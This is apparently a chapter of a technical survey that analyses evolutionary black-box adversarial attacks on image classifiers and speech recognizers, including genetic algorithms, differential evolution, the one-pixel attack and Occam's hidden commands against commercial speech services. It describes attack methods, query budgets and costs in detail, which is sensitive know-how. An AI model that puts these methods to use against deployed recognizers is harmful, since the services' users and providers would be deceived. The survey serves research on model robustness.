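Going from 5 children to 50 takes ten times as many queries but less than doubles the improvement. In this model, using one child per generation is most efficient, and this amounts to random search. Larger generations still save time, because the attacker can submit all the children at once. They could also save queries if crossover combined useful changes from different members, a benefit the model leaves out.

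The effect of crossover in GenAttack depends on the temperature τ, which is 0.1 by default in the released program. At that setting, a lead of 1 in fitness makes a member about 22,000 times as likely to be selected, so in the three-member example nearly every child would have A as both parents. In a population of six where the best member leads each of the others by 0.5, about 94% of children are mutated copies of the best member. If the lead is only 0.1, the share falls to about 12%, and crossover combines different members more often. Even then, the members are probably close relatives, since strong selection quickly fills a small population with descendants of the same few individuals.

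GenAttack lies between a population method and a random search that tries five changes at a time. Alzantot and colleagues tested different population sizes and mutation rates, but not a version without crossover, so their results don't establish that combining members of the population helped.

### Adding perturbation size to the fitness

GenAttack stops at its first success, but Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, keep searching for a smaller perturbation. Until an untargeted attack succeeds, their fitness function is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. After success, they also subtract a penalty for the size of the perturbation. They measure size with an S-shaped function of each pixel's change, which they argue is closer to human perception than the L2 norm.

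The population matters more here than in GenAttack. On ImageNet, each generation has 50 children, and the fittest members of the combined parents and children survive. Crossover also matters more, because mutation only multiplies existing changes by a factor between 0 and 2, so it can't reverse the sign of a change or alter a pixel that no starting member altered. Every perturbation therefore recombines the starting noise patterns, with some values rescaled.

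The paper's selection rule has the same sign problem as GenAttack's printed crossover rule. It divides each member's fitness by the sum of all the fitnesses. Before the first success every fitness is negative, so less fit members are more likely to be selected. For example, two members with fitnesses of −0.2 and −0.6 would have selection chances of 25% and 75%. The problem doesn't arise in the paper's worked example because all its values are positive. The search could still progress under this rule, because only the fittest members survive.

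On three ImageNet classifiers, POBA-GA first succeeded after an average of 471 to 536 queries, with success rates of 95% to 98%. AutoZOOM needed about 1,700 queries but succeeded on every image. The paper also reports that POBA-GA's perturbations were roughly a quarter to a third the size of AutoZOOM's, but those appear to be the sizes at the end of the full run, after about 3,600 to 3,800 queries, rather than at the first success. The two attacks also had no common limit on perturbation size. POBA-GA's first success comes after only about ten generations, and without a test of the starting noise alone, it is unclear how much those generations contributed.

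### Dropping crossover

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) keeps only one parent. In each generation, the attack picks one or more random pixels and creates several children that give those pixels different random colors. The child with the lowest probability for the correct class becomes the next parent, even if it is worse than the current one. EvoBA is untargeted and works under an L0 limit.

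With 15 children per generation, EvoBA fooled ResNet-50 on all 50 ImageNet images tested, using an average of 1,242 queries and a median of 728.5. It changed an average of 247 of each image's 150,528 values. The discrete-cosine version of SimBA, another simple random search, averaged 1,283 queries with a 97.8% success rate. However, EvoBA's perturbations had about twice the Euclidean length, so the two results are not directly comparable.

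Generation size involves the same trade-off as in GenAttack. On MNIST, increasing the number of children from 10 to 40 raised the average number of queries from 301 to 894 and reduced the average number of changed pixels from 29 to 22. With more children, the attack finds better changes and so needs fewer of them, but each change takes more queries.

Ilie and colleagues also tested a purely random attack, which changes many pixels at once and starts again from the original image after each failure. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 69.5% of images, compared with 100% for EvoBA, though it was ahead of EvoBA at budgets below 112 queries. Because both attacks search the same kind of perturbation, the result shows that building on earlier progress helps. Testing whether several children per generation also help would require a comparison with a random search that tries one pixel change at a time and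 keeps the improvements.

### Adding a population to the Square Attack

QuEry Attack, an untargeted L∞ attack, comes closer to such a test. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper describe it in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022). Its two main ingredients, a starting pattern of vertical stripes and mutations that change square patches, come from the Square Attack. It adds a population of 70, crossover and elitism. It chooses each parent by tournament selection, drawing 25 members at random and taking the fittest. This depends only on the members' ranking, so negative fitnesses cause no trouble.

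Lapid and colleagues compared the two attacks on 200 images per dataset, allowing up to 84,000 queries on ImageNet. The results below are for the strictest L∞ limit they tried, 6/255 (about 0.024).

| ImageNet classifier | QuEry Attack: success, median queries | Square Attack: success, median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ResNet-50 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
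| VGG-16-BN | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |

The attacks perform almost equally well, and the population had few generations in which to improve the results. The first generation uses 70 queries, so a median of 276 queries is about four generations. At limits of 12/255 and above, every ImageNet median for QuEry Attack is 22 queries or fewer. At least half of the attacks at these limits therefore succeeded with a striped image from the starting population, before any selection or crossover. Lapid and colleagues note that the stripes were "highly potent".

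On CIFAR-10, QuEry Attack often has a higher success rate than the Square Attack, but the Square Attack baseline looks unreliable. The baseline's success rate on Inception-v3 falls from 95.5% at a perturbation limit of 6/255 to 89.5% at 24/255. The larger limit permits every perturbation that the smaller one does, so a properly configured attack shouldn't do noticeably worse with it. The ImageNet comparison is probably more reliable, and it gives no clear sign that adding a population to the Square Attack saves queries.

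### Recent genetic attacks

More recent work has tried other forms of crossover. *MoCo-EA* (2026) creates children using Bézier curves, smooth curves between two points, instead of mixing the parents' values. It starts from random perturbations or the output of projected gradient descent. Only the random start is comparable with GenAttack, which uses no gradients. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves vectors in a latent space, a compressed representation of images, rather than pixel changes. In its preliminary tests, exchanging a continuous stretch of values between parents worked better than splitting them at one point or averaging them.

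Comparing crossover methods with one another only shows which is best. Testing whether an attack needs crossover at all requires comparing it with a random search that uses the same starting points, mutations and size limit. Such comparisons are still uncommon enough that Zarzecki and Arabas described the effect of the optimizer on score-based attacks as "under-explored" in August 2026.

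## Evolutionary attacks on speech recognizers

A speech recognizer turns recorded sound into text. The simplest kind is a classifier that assigns a short clip to one of a few fixed words, and it can be attacked in much the same way as an image classifier. A full transcription system can return any sentence, so it has no list of classes. In the first half of 2018, researchers extended genetic-algorithm attacks from word classifiers to full transcription systems, and the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 87% to 35%.

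### How sound differs from images

Speech recordings usually contain 16,000 samples per second, so a five-second clip has 80,000. An ImageNet photograph has more values, but the number is harder to reduce for speech. Image attacks enlarge a coarse grid, which in audio would remove the perturbation's high frequencies. A smooth perturbation with one free value for every six samples contains almost nothing above 1.3 kHz, and much of the information that distinguishes consonants is above that frequency.

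Many recognizers first convert the waveform into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). They cut the sound into short windows, measure the energy in frequency bands spaced to match human hearing, take logarithms and apply a cosine transform. Each step has a usable derivative almost everywhere. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, nevertheless argued that gradients can't pass through these steps efficiently, and gave this as a reason to use a genetic algorithm. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) described a gradient attack on DeepSpeech, a full transcription system. The remaining advantage of genetic algorithms, as with images, is that they don't need the model's weights.

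DeepSpeech divides each second of sound into 50 frames and gives a probability for every character in each frame, plus a blank symbol. To read off the text, the program takes the most likely symbol in each frame, merges repeated neighbors and deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "aab--b" becomes "abb". Many frame sequences π produce the same phrase p, so the probability of the phrase is a sum over all of them:

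P(p | x) = Σ over π that reduce to p of Πᵢ P(πᵢ in frame i | x).

The negative logarithm of this probability, called the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, can serve as the fitness, as the margin does in image attacks. But computing it requires the probabilities for every frame, and commercial services return only a transcript, sometimes with a confidence score. A transcript is more informative than a class label because an attacker can count the character or word edits needed to turn it into the target.

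Audibility takes the place of a pixel limit. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²),

where higher values mean a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the clip's Euclidean length, and at 10 dB about a third. Some papers instead give the correlation between the original and the altered waveform. If the perturbation is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of 0.999 corresponds to about 27 dB, 0.98 to 14 dB and 0.946 to only 9 dB, so a correlation above 90% can still mean obvious noise.

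Neither measure accounts for auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch and time. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used masking to shape the perturbations of a white-box attack. The attack kept a 100% success rate on full-sentence targets, and a listening study confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible.

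### Single-word commands

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network that recognizes one-second commands such as "yes", "no" and "stop". Their genetic algorithm resembles GenAttack, with softmax selection and a fitness based on the target word's score, but the version printed in the paper has no elitism. Each audio value is a 16-bit number, and the attack adds noise only to the eight lowest-order bits of a random subset of values. If the noise stays within those bits, no value changes by more than 255 of the 65,536 possible levels, or 0.4% of the range. That is much less than the 5% common in attacks on images, but speech is often much quieter than full volume, and noise is easy to hear in the pauses.

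The targeted attack was run on 500 clips, with nine target words per clip and up to 500 generations per attempt. It succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 cases, and the untargeted version always succeeded. Twenty-three people labeled 1,500 of the successful clips without knowing the original or target word. They chose the original word 89% of the time, the target 0.6% and something else 9.4%. The listeners did not judge how noisy the clips were. They also did not label the unaltered recordings, so it is unclear how much of the 9.4% is ordinary mishearing.

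### From single words to phrases

In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepSpeech using the CTC loss as the fitness function. The target for each of 100 recordings was two words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English. Mutations added noise filtered to frequencies above 7 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive.

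The mutation probability p changes with each generation according to a rule they call momentum mutation:

p_new = α · p_old + β / |S_now − S_before|.

Here S is the best score in a generation, and α and β are constants. If the score improves by a steady amount Δ per generation, p settles at β / ((1 − α)Δ), so halving the rate of progress doubles the mutation rate. The higher rate is meant to help when several small changes must accumulate before any of them improves the score. GenAttack instead reduces mutation when the search stalls. The printed rule divides by zero if the best score doesn't change, and it doesn't keep p below 1, so a working program needs safeguards. Taori and colleagues say the search converges faster with this rule than with a constant mutation rate, but they give no figures.

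The population makes good progress at first because most of the transcript is wrong and many changes improve it. Near the target, only a letter or two may still be wrong. One frame of a five-second clip covers 320 of its 80,000 values. If the missing letter depends mainly on one frame, a mutation that scatters noise over the clip puts 99.6% of its changes elsewhere, where they help little and may spoil letters that are already right. Momentum mutation probably makes this worse because it adds more noise when progress slows.

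The attack therefore switches methods once the best transcript is within two edits of the target, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. It stops breeding and estimates the gradient at the best member by changing one value at a time, as ZOO does. A full estimate would take 80,000 queries for a five-second clip, so each generation tests only 100 randomly chosen values. On the same rough assumption about frames, only about a third of these generations would test any value in the frame that matters. The method's advantage is that it leaves irrelevant values almost unchanged, since their estimated gradients are close to zero.

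Within 3,000 generations, 35% of the attacks produced the exact target phrase. The altered recordings had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals. Taori and colleagues list Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack at 100% success and 99.9% correlation.

They also report that the final transcripts were 89.25% similar to the targets, with an average of 2.3 edits remaining. However, their formula divides the number of edits by the length of the original transcript, which the two averages imply was about 21 characters. A target of two common words is probably about half that long, so dividing by the target's length would give a similarity nearer 80%.

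Since the successes count as zero edits, the failures must average about 3.5 edits from the target. That is above the threshold for switching, so many of the failed runs probably ended in the genetic phase. Taori and colleagues give no results for either phase alone. But *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later attack based on selective gradient estimation reached 98% success in the same setting. The genetic phase was probably the weaker of the two.

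### Two objectives and only a transcript

Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, attacked speech recognizers without using frame probabilities. They scored each candidate on two objectives, the distance between its MFCCs and the original's and the edit distance between transcripts. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The search keeps the candidates that no other dominates, so the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance how to weigh added noise against transcription errors.

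The crossover step averages the parents' waveforms in three different proportions. An equal average of two unrelated noise patterns is about 30% weaker than either, so crossover itself makes the perturbations quieter.

The untargeted attack raised DeepSpeech's errors from 0.5 to 5.4 with a simple multi-objective genetic algorithm. It raised them to 3.7 with NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that also favors candidates in less crowded parts of the trade-off. The paper calls these figures word error rates, but they appear to be the average number of wrong words per clip. NSGA-II did better than the simple algorithm on Kaldi, another open-source recognizer. In targeted attacks, the best transcripts differed from the target by an average of 1.5 words on DeepSpeech and 3.3 on Kaldi. For example, one attack aimed for "all of these" and got "all of these shapes". The paper doesn't report how often the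 transcript matched the target exactly.

In a test, 27 listeners did no better than chance at telling altered clips from originals, although 27% said they heard ticks in the background.

Khare and colleagues also reran the attack by Taori and colleagues. The rerun's final transcriptions were an average of 5.0 words from the target. The original sentences were only about five or six words away, so the rerun barely made progress. Taori and colleagues had ended 2.3 characters away on shorter targets. The rerun may have stopped too early, and it is weak evidence that two objectives work better than one.

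*Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization* (Ishida and Ono, 2020) uses a similar search to find perturbations that an attacker can play over someone's speech without synchronizing the two.

### Searching one group of values at a time

Occam, the attack by Zheng and colleagues, is stricter about what counts as progress. A candidate's score is its distance from the original recording if the recognizer returns exactly the target phrase, and infinity otherwise. The search therefore starts from synthesized speech that says the target phrase and moves toward the original:

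1. Use 15 queries to find a point near the decision boundary on the line between the current audio and the original.
2. Divide the audio values into groups.
3. Try 30 changes to one group while the rest of the clip keeps its best values so far. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns from successful steps, draws each change, with an added pull toward the original.
4. Keep a change if it brings the clip closer to the original and the transcript still matches the target.
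5. Move to the next group, and start a new cycle after the last one.

The attack uses cooperative co-evolution, evolving groups of values separately but testing each change as part of a complete clip. A group can contain consecutive values, random ones, or values chosen by how much CMA-ES has learned to vary them. As it runs, the attack adjusts the group size and favors groupings that have worked. It also strengthens the pull toward the original after each success and weakens it after each failure, so that about one proposal in five succeeds.

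Zheng and colleagues tested ten commands on speech services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, using 30,000 queries per clip (10,000 for Google). The table gives the averages for the label-only attacks.

| Attack | Average SNR |
|---|---|
| Occam | 14.37 dB |
| Boundary attack (random walk) | 8.53 dB |
| CMA-ES without cooperative co-evolution | 7.11 dB |
| Differential evolution | 6.37 dB |
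| HopSkipJump (estimated gradients) | 6.33 dB |
| Opt-attack (estimated gradients) | 6.17 dB |

All six attacks have a 100% success rate because they start from audio that already succeeds, so the noise level is the more useful comparison. Occam's 7.26 dB lead over plain CMA-ES corresponds to a perturbation with less than half the norm. The boundary attack also did better than plain CMA-ES, although it doesn't learn from earlier steps how to shape its noise. Working on one group at a time therefore seems to matter more than CMA-ES itself. The comparison doesn't include a boundary attack with the same grouping, which would settle the question.

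The search is expensive. In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) put the price of 300,000 queries to Google's service at about $1,200, so a 30,000-query attack would cost roughly $120.

### Do these attacks still work?

In the most direct retest of Occam, *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran it against services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. It succeeded on all ten commands on each service, with an average SNR of 12.54 dB. Their own attack, which optimizes the audio on several substitute networks, also succeeded every time, with no queries to the target and an SNR of 21.91 dB.

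Occam hid commands in songs, but people could often hear them. When they used headphones, 38 listeners reported speech in 95% of Occam's clips. After a second hearing, they recognized the hidden command 55% of the time, compared with 23% for the substitute-network attack.

*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) isolates the effect of the search space by running the same evolutionary search in two spaces. Both searches attacked Whisper tiny, a small version of OpenAI's recognizer, using only its transcripts. One blended Gaussian noise into the waveform. The other worked inside a speech synthesizer that represents each speech sound by 512 numbers, and chose one weight per sound for blending those numbers with noise. Ten listeners rated the audio quality from 1 to 5.

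| Attack | Transcripts changed | Audio quality | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution on the waveform | 99% | 1.24 | 7,039 |
| Evolution in the synthesizer | 98% | 4.81 | 5,067 |
| White-box gradient attack | 100% | 3.73 | 200 |

Unaltered synthetic speech scored 4.92. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues call the gap between methods "structural, not algorithmic". The choice of space clearly matters, but the gradient attack's score of 3.73 indicates that much better perturbations exist than the waveform search found.

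The synthesizer results have a different weakness. The listeners rated clarity and coherence but did not write down the words they heard. If a search changes the pronunciation of "light" until it sounds like "night", a recognizer that returns "night" is correct. Some of the 98% may therefore not be adversarial examples.

Cheng and colleagues also searched inside a speech synthesizer, and needed an average of only 35 queries on commercial services. Their attack produces commands that people can't understand, which is easier than preserving the original speech. They found that adversarial waveforms often stop working when a provider updates its recognizer, so an attacker may have to repeat the search.

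Another attack, SMACK, combines genetic search with gradient estimation and changes the rhythm and intonation of speech. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) reports an 87.6% success rate for SMACK against DeepSpeech 2, an older recognizer, but the paper's detector caught about 96% of the successful clips. When Wilbrand Peña and colleagues adapted SMACK to untargeted attacks on Whisper tiny, it changed every transcript, but listeners rated the audio only 1.31.

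Current recognizers are also vulnerable to other methods. In *IO-RAE* (2026), a non-evolutionary attack made Google's service fail on all 50 clips tested. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) found that white-box attacks almost always succeed when the recognizer runs at the numerical precision used to create them, but weaken when the precision varies. According to *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), waveform attacks often transfer poorly between recognizers, and defenses increasingly reduce their effect.

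Researchers have also used Bayesian optimization to attack audio systems, mainly those that identify speakers. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) starts from a cloned voice and uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which models good and bad settings separately, to choose how to alter parts of the sound that people barely notice. Testing such attacks on commercial systems has become harder. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon had restricted access to their speaker-recognition services by early 2025, and that two smaller vendors did not approve requests for academic testing.

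## Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Differential evolution mutates a population by adding the scaled difference between two members to a third, whereas GenAttack adds random noise whose size the attacker chooses. The best-known use of differential evolution against classifiers is the one-pixel attack, in which the attacker can change only one pixel, but to any color. This is the strictest possible L0 limit. A bright dot in a 32 × 32 photograph is often easy to see, but a person would still label the photograph correctly.

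### How differential evolution works

Each member of the population is a list of numbers. For each member xᵢ, the algorithm picks three members at random and combines them into a child:

v = x_a + F · (x_b − x_c),

where F is a constant, usually between 0 and 1. Many versions then apply crossover, which copies some entries of xᵢ into v. The child competes only with xᵢ and replaces it if its fitness is better.

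The difference between two members sets the step size. If the members' horizontal positions have a standard deviation of σ, the added term has a standard deviation of F · √2 · σ, or about 0.71σ at F = 0.5. When the members are spread across a 32-pixel-wide image, σ is about 9 and a typical step is 6 pixels. Once they are within a pixel or so of one another, most steps are shorter than a pixel. The search therefore shifts from exploration to refinement without a schedule like GenAttack's.

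The one-to-one contests also preserve diversity, because each descendant of the fittest member can replace only one existing member. In GenAttack, by contrast, the fittest member can be the parent of nearly every child in the next generation.

### Searching for one pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, describe each candidate with five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 candidates, drawing their positions at random and their color values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. Each generation produces 400 children, with F = 0.5 and no crossover, and the search runs for up to 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the fitness is the probability of a target class. On ImageNet, the attack is untargeted and minimizes the probability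 of the correct class.

The table shows how three invented candidates produce a child.

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_a | 10 | 20 | 200 | 50 | 90 |
| x_b | 14 | 22 | 250 | 30 | 100 |
| x_c | 12 | 18 | 230 | 70 | 60 |
| Child | 11 | 22 | 210 | 30 | 110 |
| Child with a plus sign | 23 | 40 | 440 | 100 | 170 |

The last row follows the formula in an early preprint by Su and colleagues, which has x_b + x_c instead of x_b − x_c. The resulting child lies outside a 32 × 32 image, and its red value exceeds the maximum of 255. The plus sign doubles every number on average, because the child is the sum of one full value and two half values. The revised text, which refers readers to the 2019 journal version, has the minus sign. The plus sign was probably a typing error that didn't affect the experiments.

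### What the success rates measure

The paper's main result, that changing one pixel can change the predicted label of 67.97% of CIFAR-10 images, comes from a modified set of images on the competition site Kaggle. The set includes rotated, clipped and blurred copies and images with bad pixels. Su and colleagues also attacked images that the networks already misclassified, using the network's own prediction as the label to change. Such images often lie close to a decision boundary, and changing the label may correct the mistake. These cases are not adversarial examples by the usual definition.

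A second experiment used only correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set. On average, its success rates were less than half those of the first experiment.

| Images and attack | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, untargeted | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Original test set, untargeted | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Kaggle, targeted | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
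| Original test set, targeted | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |

(The preprint gives 72.85% for Network in Network on the Kaggle images.) The networks differed slightly between the two experiments because Su and colleagues adjusted two of them and retrained all three, so the images are probably the main reason for the gap, but not necessarily the only one.

The untargeted Kaggle figures count an image as a success if any of nine targeted attacks on it works. Together, those attacks could use up to 360,000 queries per image. On the original test set, Su and colleagues also ran a direct untargeted attack, and its success rates were within about three percentage points of those from nine targeted attacks.

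On ImageNet, the attack changed the label that AlexNet, an early deep network, gave to 16.04% of the images. The preprint and the revised text both report this rate, but the preprint lists 150 images and the revised text lists 105. Neither number gives exactly 16.04%, since 24 of 150 is 16.00% and 17 of 105 is 16.19%. Either way, the result depends on only about 20 successes.

### The random-search control

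Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with random changes on the Kaggle images. The random attack succeeded on 49.70% of images for AllConv, 41.72% for Network in Network and 15.57% for VGG16. Differential evolution's success rates were 19, 30 and 48 percentage points higher, respectively.

The paper says the random attack used as a control tried 100 random pixels with random colors on each image, but it also says the random attack and differential evolution both used 80,000 evaluations. The 80,000 figure doesn't fit the settings for differential evolution either, which allow about 40,000 queries per target class.

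The first description, with 100 tries, is more plausible. With 80,000 tries, the random attack would have tested about 78 colors at each position in a 32 × 32 image, so it seems unlikely to have failed on three quarters of the VGG16 images on which differential evolution succeeded. With 100 tries, it would have reached less than a tenth of the positions.

If the random attack made only 100 tries, differential evolution had more than 100 times as many queries, and we could learn little about the algorithm from its higher success rate. The random attack would still show that vulnerable pixels are common on these images, because 100 tries have an even chance of success when only 0.7% of random changes work. Unlike a true random search, the random attack also doesn't build on its best try.

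### Trying every extreme color

An attacker who changes only one pixel in a small image doesn't need a search algorithm. Setting each of the three color channels to its minimum or maximum gives eight extreme colors, and trying all eight at each of the 1,024 positions takes 8,192 queries. Su and colleagues report that differential evolution took an average of 16,000 queries for AllConv, 12,400 for Network in Network and 20,000 for VGG16. Some of those queries came after the label had changed, because the targeted Kaggle attack continued until the target class reached a probability of 90%. Enumeration also tests all nine target classes in one pass, because every query returns the scores of all the classes.

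Enumeration would miss a pixel that fools the classifier only at an intermediate color. This can't happen if the margin is a linear or convex function of the three color values, since such a function reaches its maximum at a corner of the color cube. A neural network's margin may be neither, so differential evolution could succeed on some images where enumeration fails.

The reported color changes suggest this would be uncommon. A randomly chosen extreme value differs from the original by 127.5 on average, whatever the original value. A value drawn uniformly from the range differs by 64 to 127.5 on average, depending on the original. The successful CIFAR-10 attacks changed each channel by an average of 123 to 145, so most of their colors were probably extreme or close to it.

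For large images, such as AlexNet's 227 × 227-pixel input, enumeration would take 412,232 queries, compared with an average of 25,600 for differential evolution. But differential evolution makes at most 40,000 queries, too few to test even one color at every position, so the 16.04% success rate may underestimate the proportion of the images that have a vulnerable pixel.

Additional pixels also make enumeration impractical. On a CIFAR-10 image, there are about 34 million ways to give two pixels extreme colors, and about 3 × 10¹⁷ ways for five.

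### Why one pixel can be enough

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced the effect of a changed pixel through ResNet, a deep convolutional network. Each layer of such a network produces a set of feature maps, grids that record how strongly the layer responds at each position. A propagation map shows the largest difference between the original and altered images at each position:

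PMᵢ[a, b] = max over k of (FMᵢₖ[a, b] − FM′ᵢₖ[a, b]).

Here i is the layer, k indexes its feature maps, and FM′ comes from the altered image. The printed formula leaves out responses that increase, although the abstract refers to absolute differences, which would include them.

In a successful attack, the change starts small and spreads until it strongly affects more than a quarter of the last layer's map, but some failed attacks spread in much the same way. One spread at least as strongly and reduced the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. Another spread widely but reduced confidence by only one percentage point. The averages for 318 successful attacks and 682 failed ones were also similar.

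A change to one pixel inevitably spreads to some extent in a convolutional network, because each filter combines a position with its neighbors and the area that the pixel can affect grows from layer to layer. Propagation maps show how a local change reaches the network's output, but they don't explain why some changes alter the label and others don't.

In a second, more informative experiment, Vargas and Su applied each successful pixel change once at a random neighboring pixel and once at a random position anywhere in the image.

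| Network | Works at a neighboring pixel | Works at a random pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 31.3% | 3.1% |

Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerability lies in receptive fields (the image regions that feed into a unit of the network) rather than in individual pixels. But about two thirds of the changes stopped working when moved by one pixel, so the exact position also matters.

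The result helps explain why differential evolution can make progress. A position next to a successful pixel is 7 to 10 times as likely to work as a random one, so small steps from good candidates are worthwhile. The result also makes the claim of 80,000 random tries less plausible. If a single try at a random position works 3% to 5% of the time with a suitable color, 80,000 tries should find a vulnerable pixel on almost every image that has one.

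### Three and five pixels

On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues raised untargeted success to 86.53% with three pixels, but five pixels gave almost the same result, 86.34%. Five pixels allow every change that three do, so a thorough search on the same network should do at least as well. The search may have had too few queries to make use of the two extra pixels, or the two tests may have used different networks, since the paper is inconsistent about which network the five-pixel attack targeted.

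Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, tried to make five-pixel changes less visible. Their attack minimizes a fitness function that weights the probability of the original class by 0.25 and the average color change by 0.75. On AllConv, increasing the scale factor F from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the success rate only from 70.63% to 72.00%, while the average change per channel grew from 20.3 to 25.7.

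Su and colleagues also tested crossover of positions and colors, separately and together. Success rates across nine settings ranged from 70.9% to 72.3%. With 500 images, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so the results show no benefit from crossover. They suggest that a pixel's position and color work only in combination, so exchanging one without the other doesn't help. The attacks used the full 40,000 queries on average.

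### Random search over sets of pixels

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, replaced the population with a single candidate, a set of k pixels with their new colors. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each one of the eight extreme colors.
2. Exchange some of them for unchanged pixels, and give the new pixels random extreme colors.
3. Query the classifier and keep the exchange if it reduces the loss, which for untargeted attacks is the margin loss.
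4. Repeat, exchanging fewer pixels as the search proceeds.

They tested it on ImageNet with k = 50, about 0.1% of the pixels, and up to 10,000 queries. The table gives the share of all images that the classifier got wrong after the attack, including those it had already misclassified.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD₀, white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | 61.4% | 51.8% |
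| CornerSearch, 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |

PGD₀ adapts projected gradient descent to an L0 limit. CornerSearch tries all eight extreme colors at every pixel, then searches for a combination of these changes. Its result, from only 100 images, suggests that testing pixels separately is a poor way to choose a set of 50.

With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded against VGG-16 on every image, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25. The low median largely reflects the classifier's sensitivity to this kind of random change, as with tiled noise.

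*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) has a simple model that explains why one candidate can be enough. Suppose an image has N pixels, of which h are helpful to the attack, and the attack succeeds once its set of k pixels contains r helpful ones. If the set now contains j of them, a random swap improves it only when it removes one of the k − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the h − j helpful ones outside. Starting with none, the expected number of swaps is

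Σ k(N − k) / ((k − j)(h − j)), summing over j from 0 to r − 1.

For N = 1,024, k = 20, h = 50 and r = 10, this is about 300. A search that draws a new set each time would succeed at most once in about 70 million tries. In this model, nearly all the benefit comes from keeping improvements, which requires neither a population nor crossover. The model assumes that the pixels' effects add up. This was nearly true at the stages of the search where the paper measured it, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 between predicted and actual effects.

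### Fewer pixels and smaller changes

Sparse-RS always changes the full number of pixels, by large amounts. In 2023, Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proposed an evolutionary attack that also tries to reduce the perturbation. It adds −1, 0 or 1 to each color channel of the chosen pixels, on a scale where the brightest value is 1, so each channel becomes extreme or stays as it was. It compares two candidates by these rules:

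- A candidate that fools the classifier beats one that doesn't.
- If both fool it, the one with the smaller Euclidean length wins.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss wins.

These rules rank any two candidates by a fixed priority, unless they tie, even though Williams and Li call the method multi-objective. The speech attack by Khare and colleagues instead kept candidates with a range of trade-offs between objectives.

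The comparison with Sparse-RS is unusually fair, because Williams and Li gave it the same rules and the option of leaving channels unchanged. Both attacks had 1,000 queries per image and could change up to 24 pixels. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, the evolutionary attack had untargeted success rates of 84.4% and 76.9%, compared with 83.5% and 76.1% for the adapted Sparse-RS. It changed about 15 pixels on average, compared with 21. (The table's caption appears to reverse the targeted and untargeted results, since the text describes them the other way round.)

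The Euclidean lengths can't be correct as printed. If 24 pixels change by at most 1 in each channel, the length can't exceed √72, or about 8.5, but the table gives averages of up to 15.9 for Sparse-RS. These may be squared lengths or use another scale, so the pixel counts are easier to interpret.

Recombination is unlikely to explain the smaller number of pixels, because the population has only two members and Williams and Li found that removing crossover made no difference. They also tuned the mutation rate on one of the two classifiers, while Sparse-RS kept its original settings. The advantage could come from this tuning or from keeping a second candidate.

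### Recent attacks and current networks

*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists later sparse attacks that instead rearrange existing pixels, use reinforcement learning to place patches, or take replacement pixels from a synthetic image. SparseEvo, which works when the attacker sees only labels, starts from an image that already fools the classifier and evolves a mask of which pixels to restore. According to *RLGPA* (2026), SparseEvo performs strongly on both convolutional networks and transformers.

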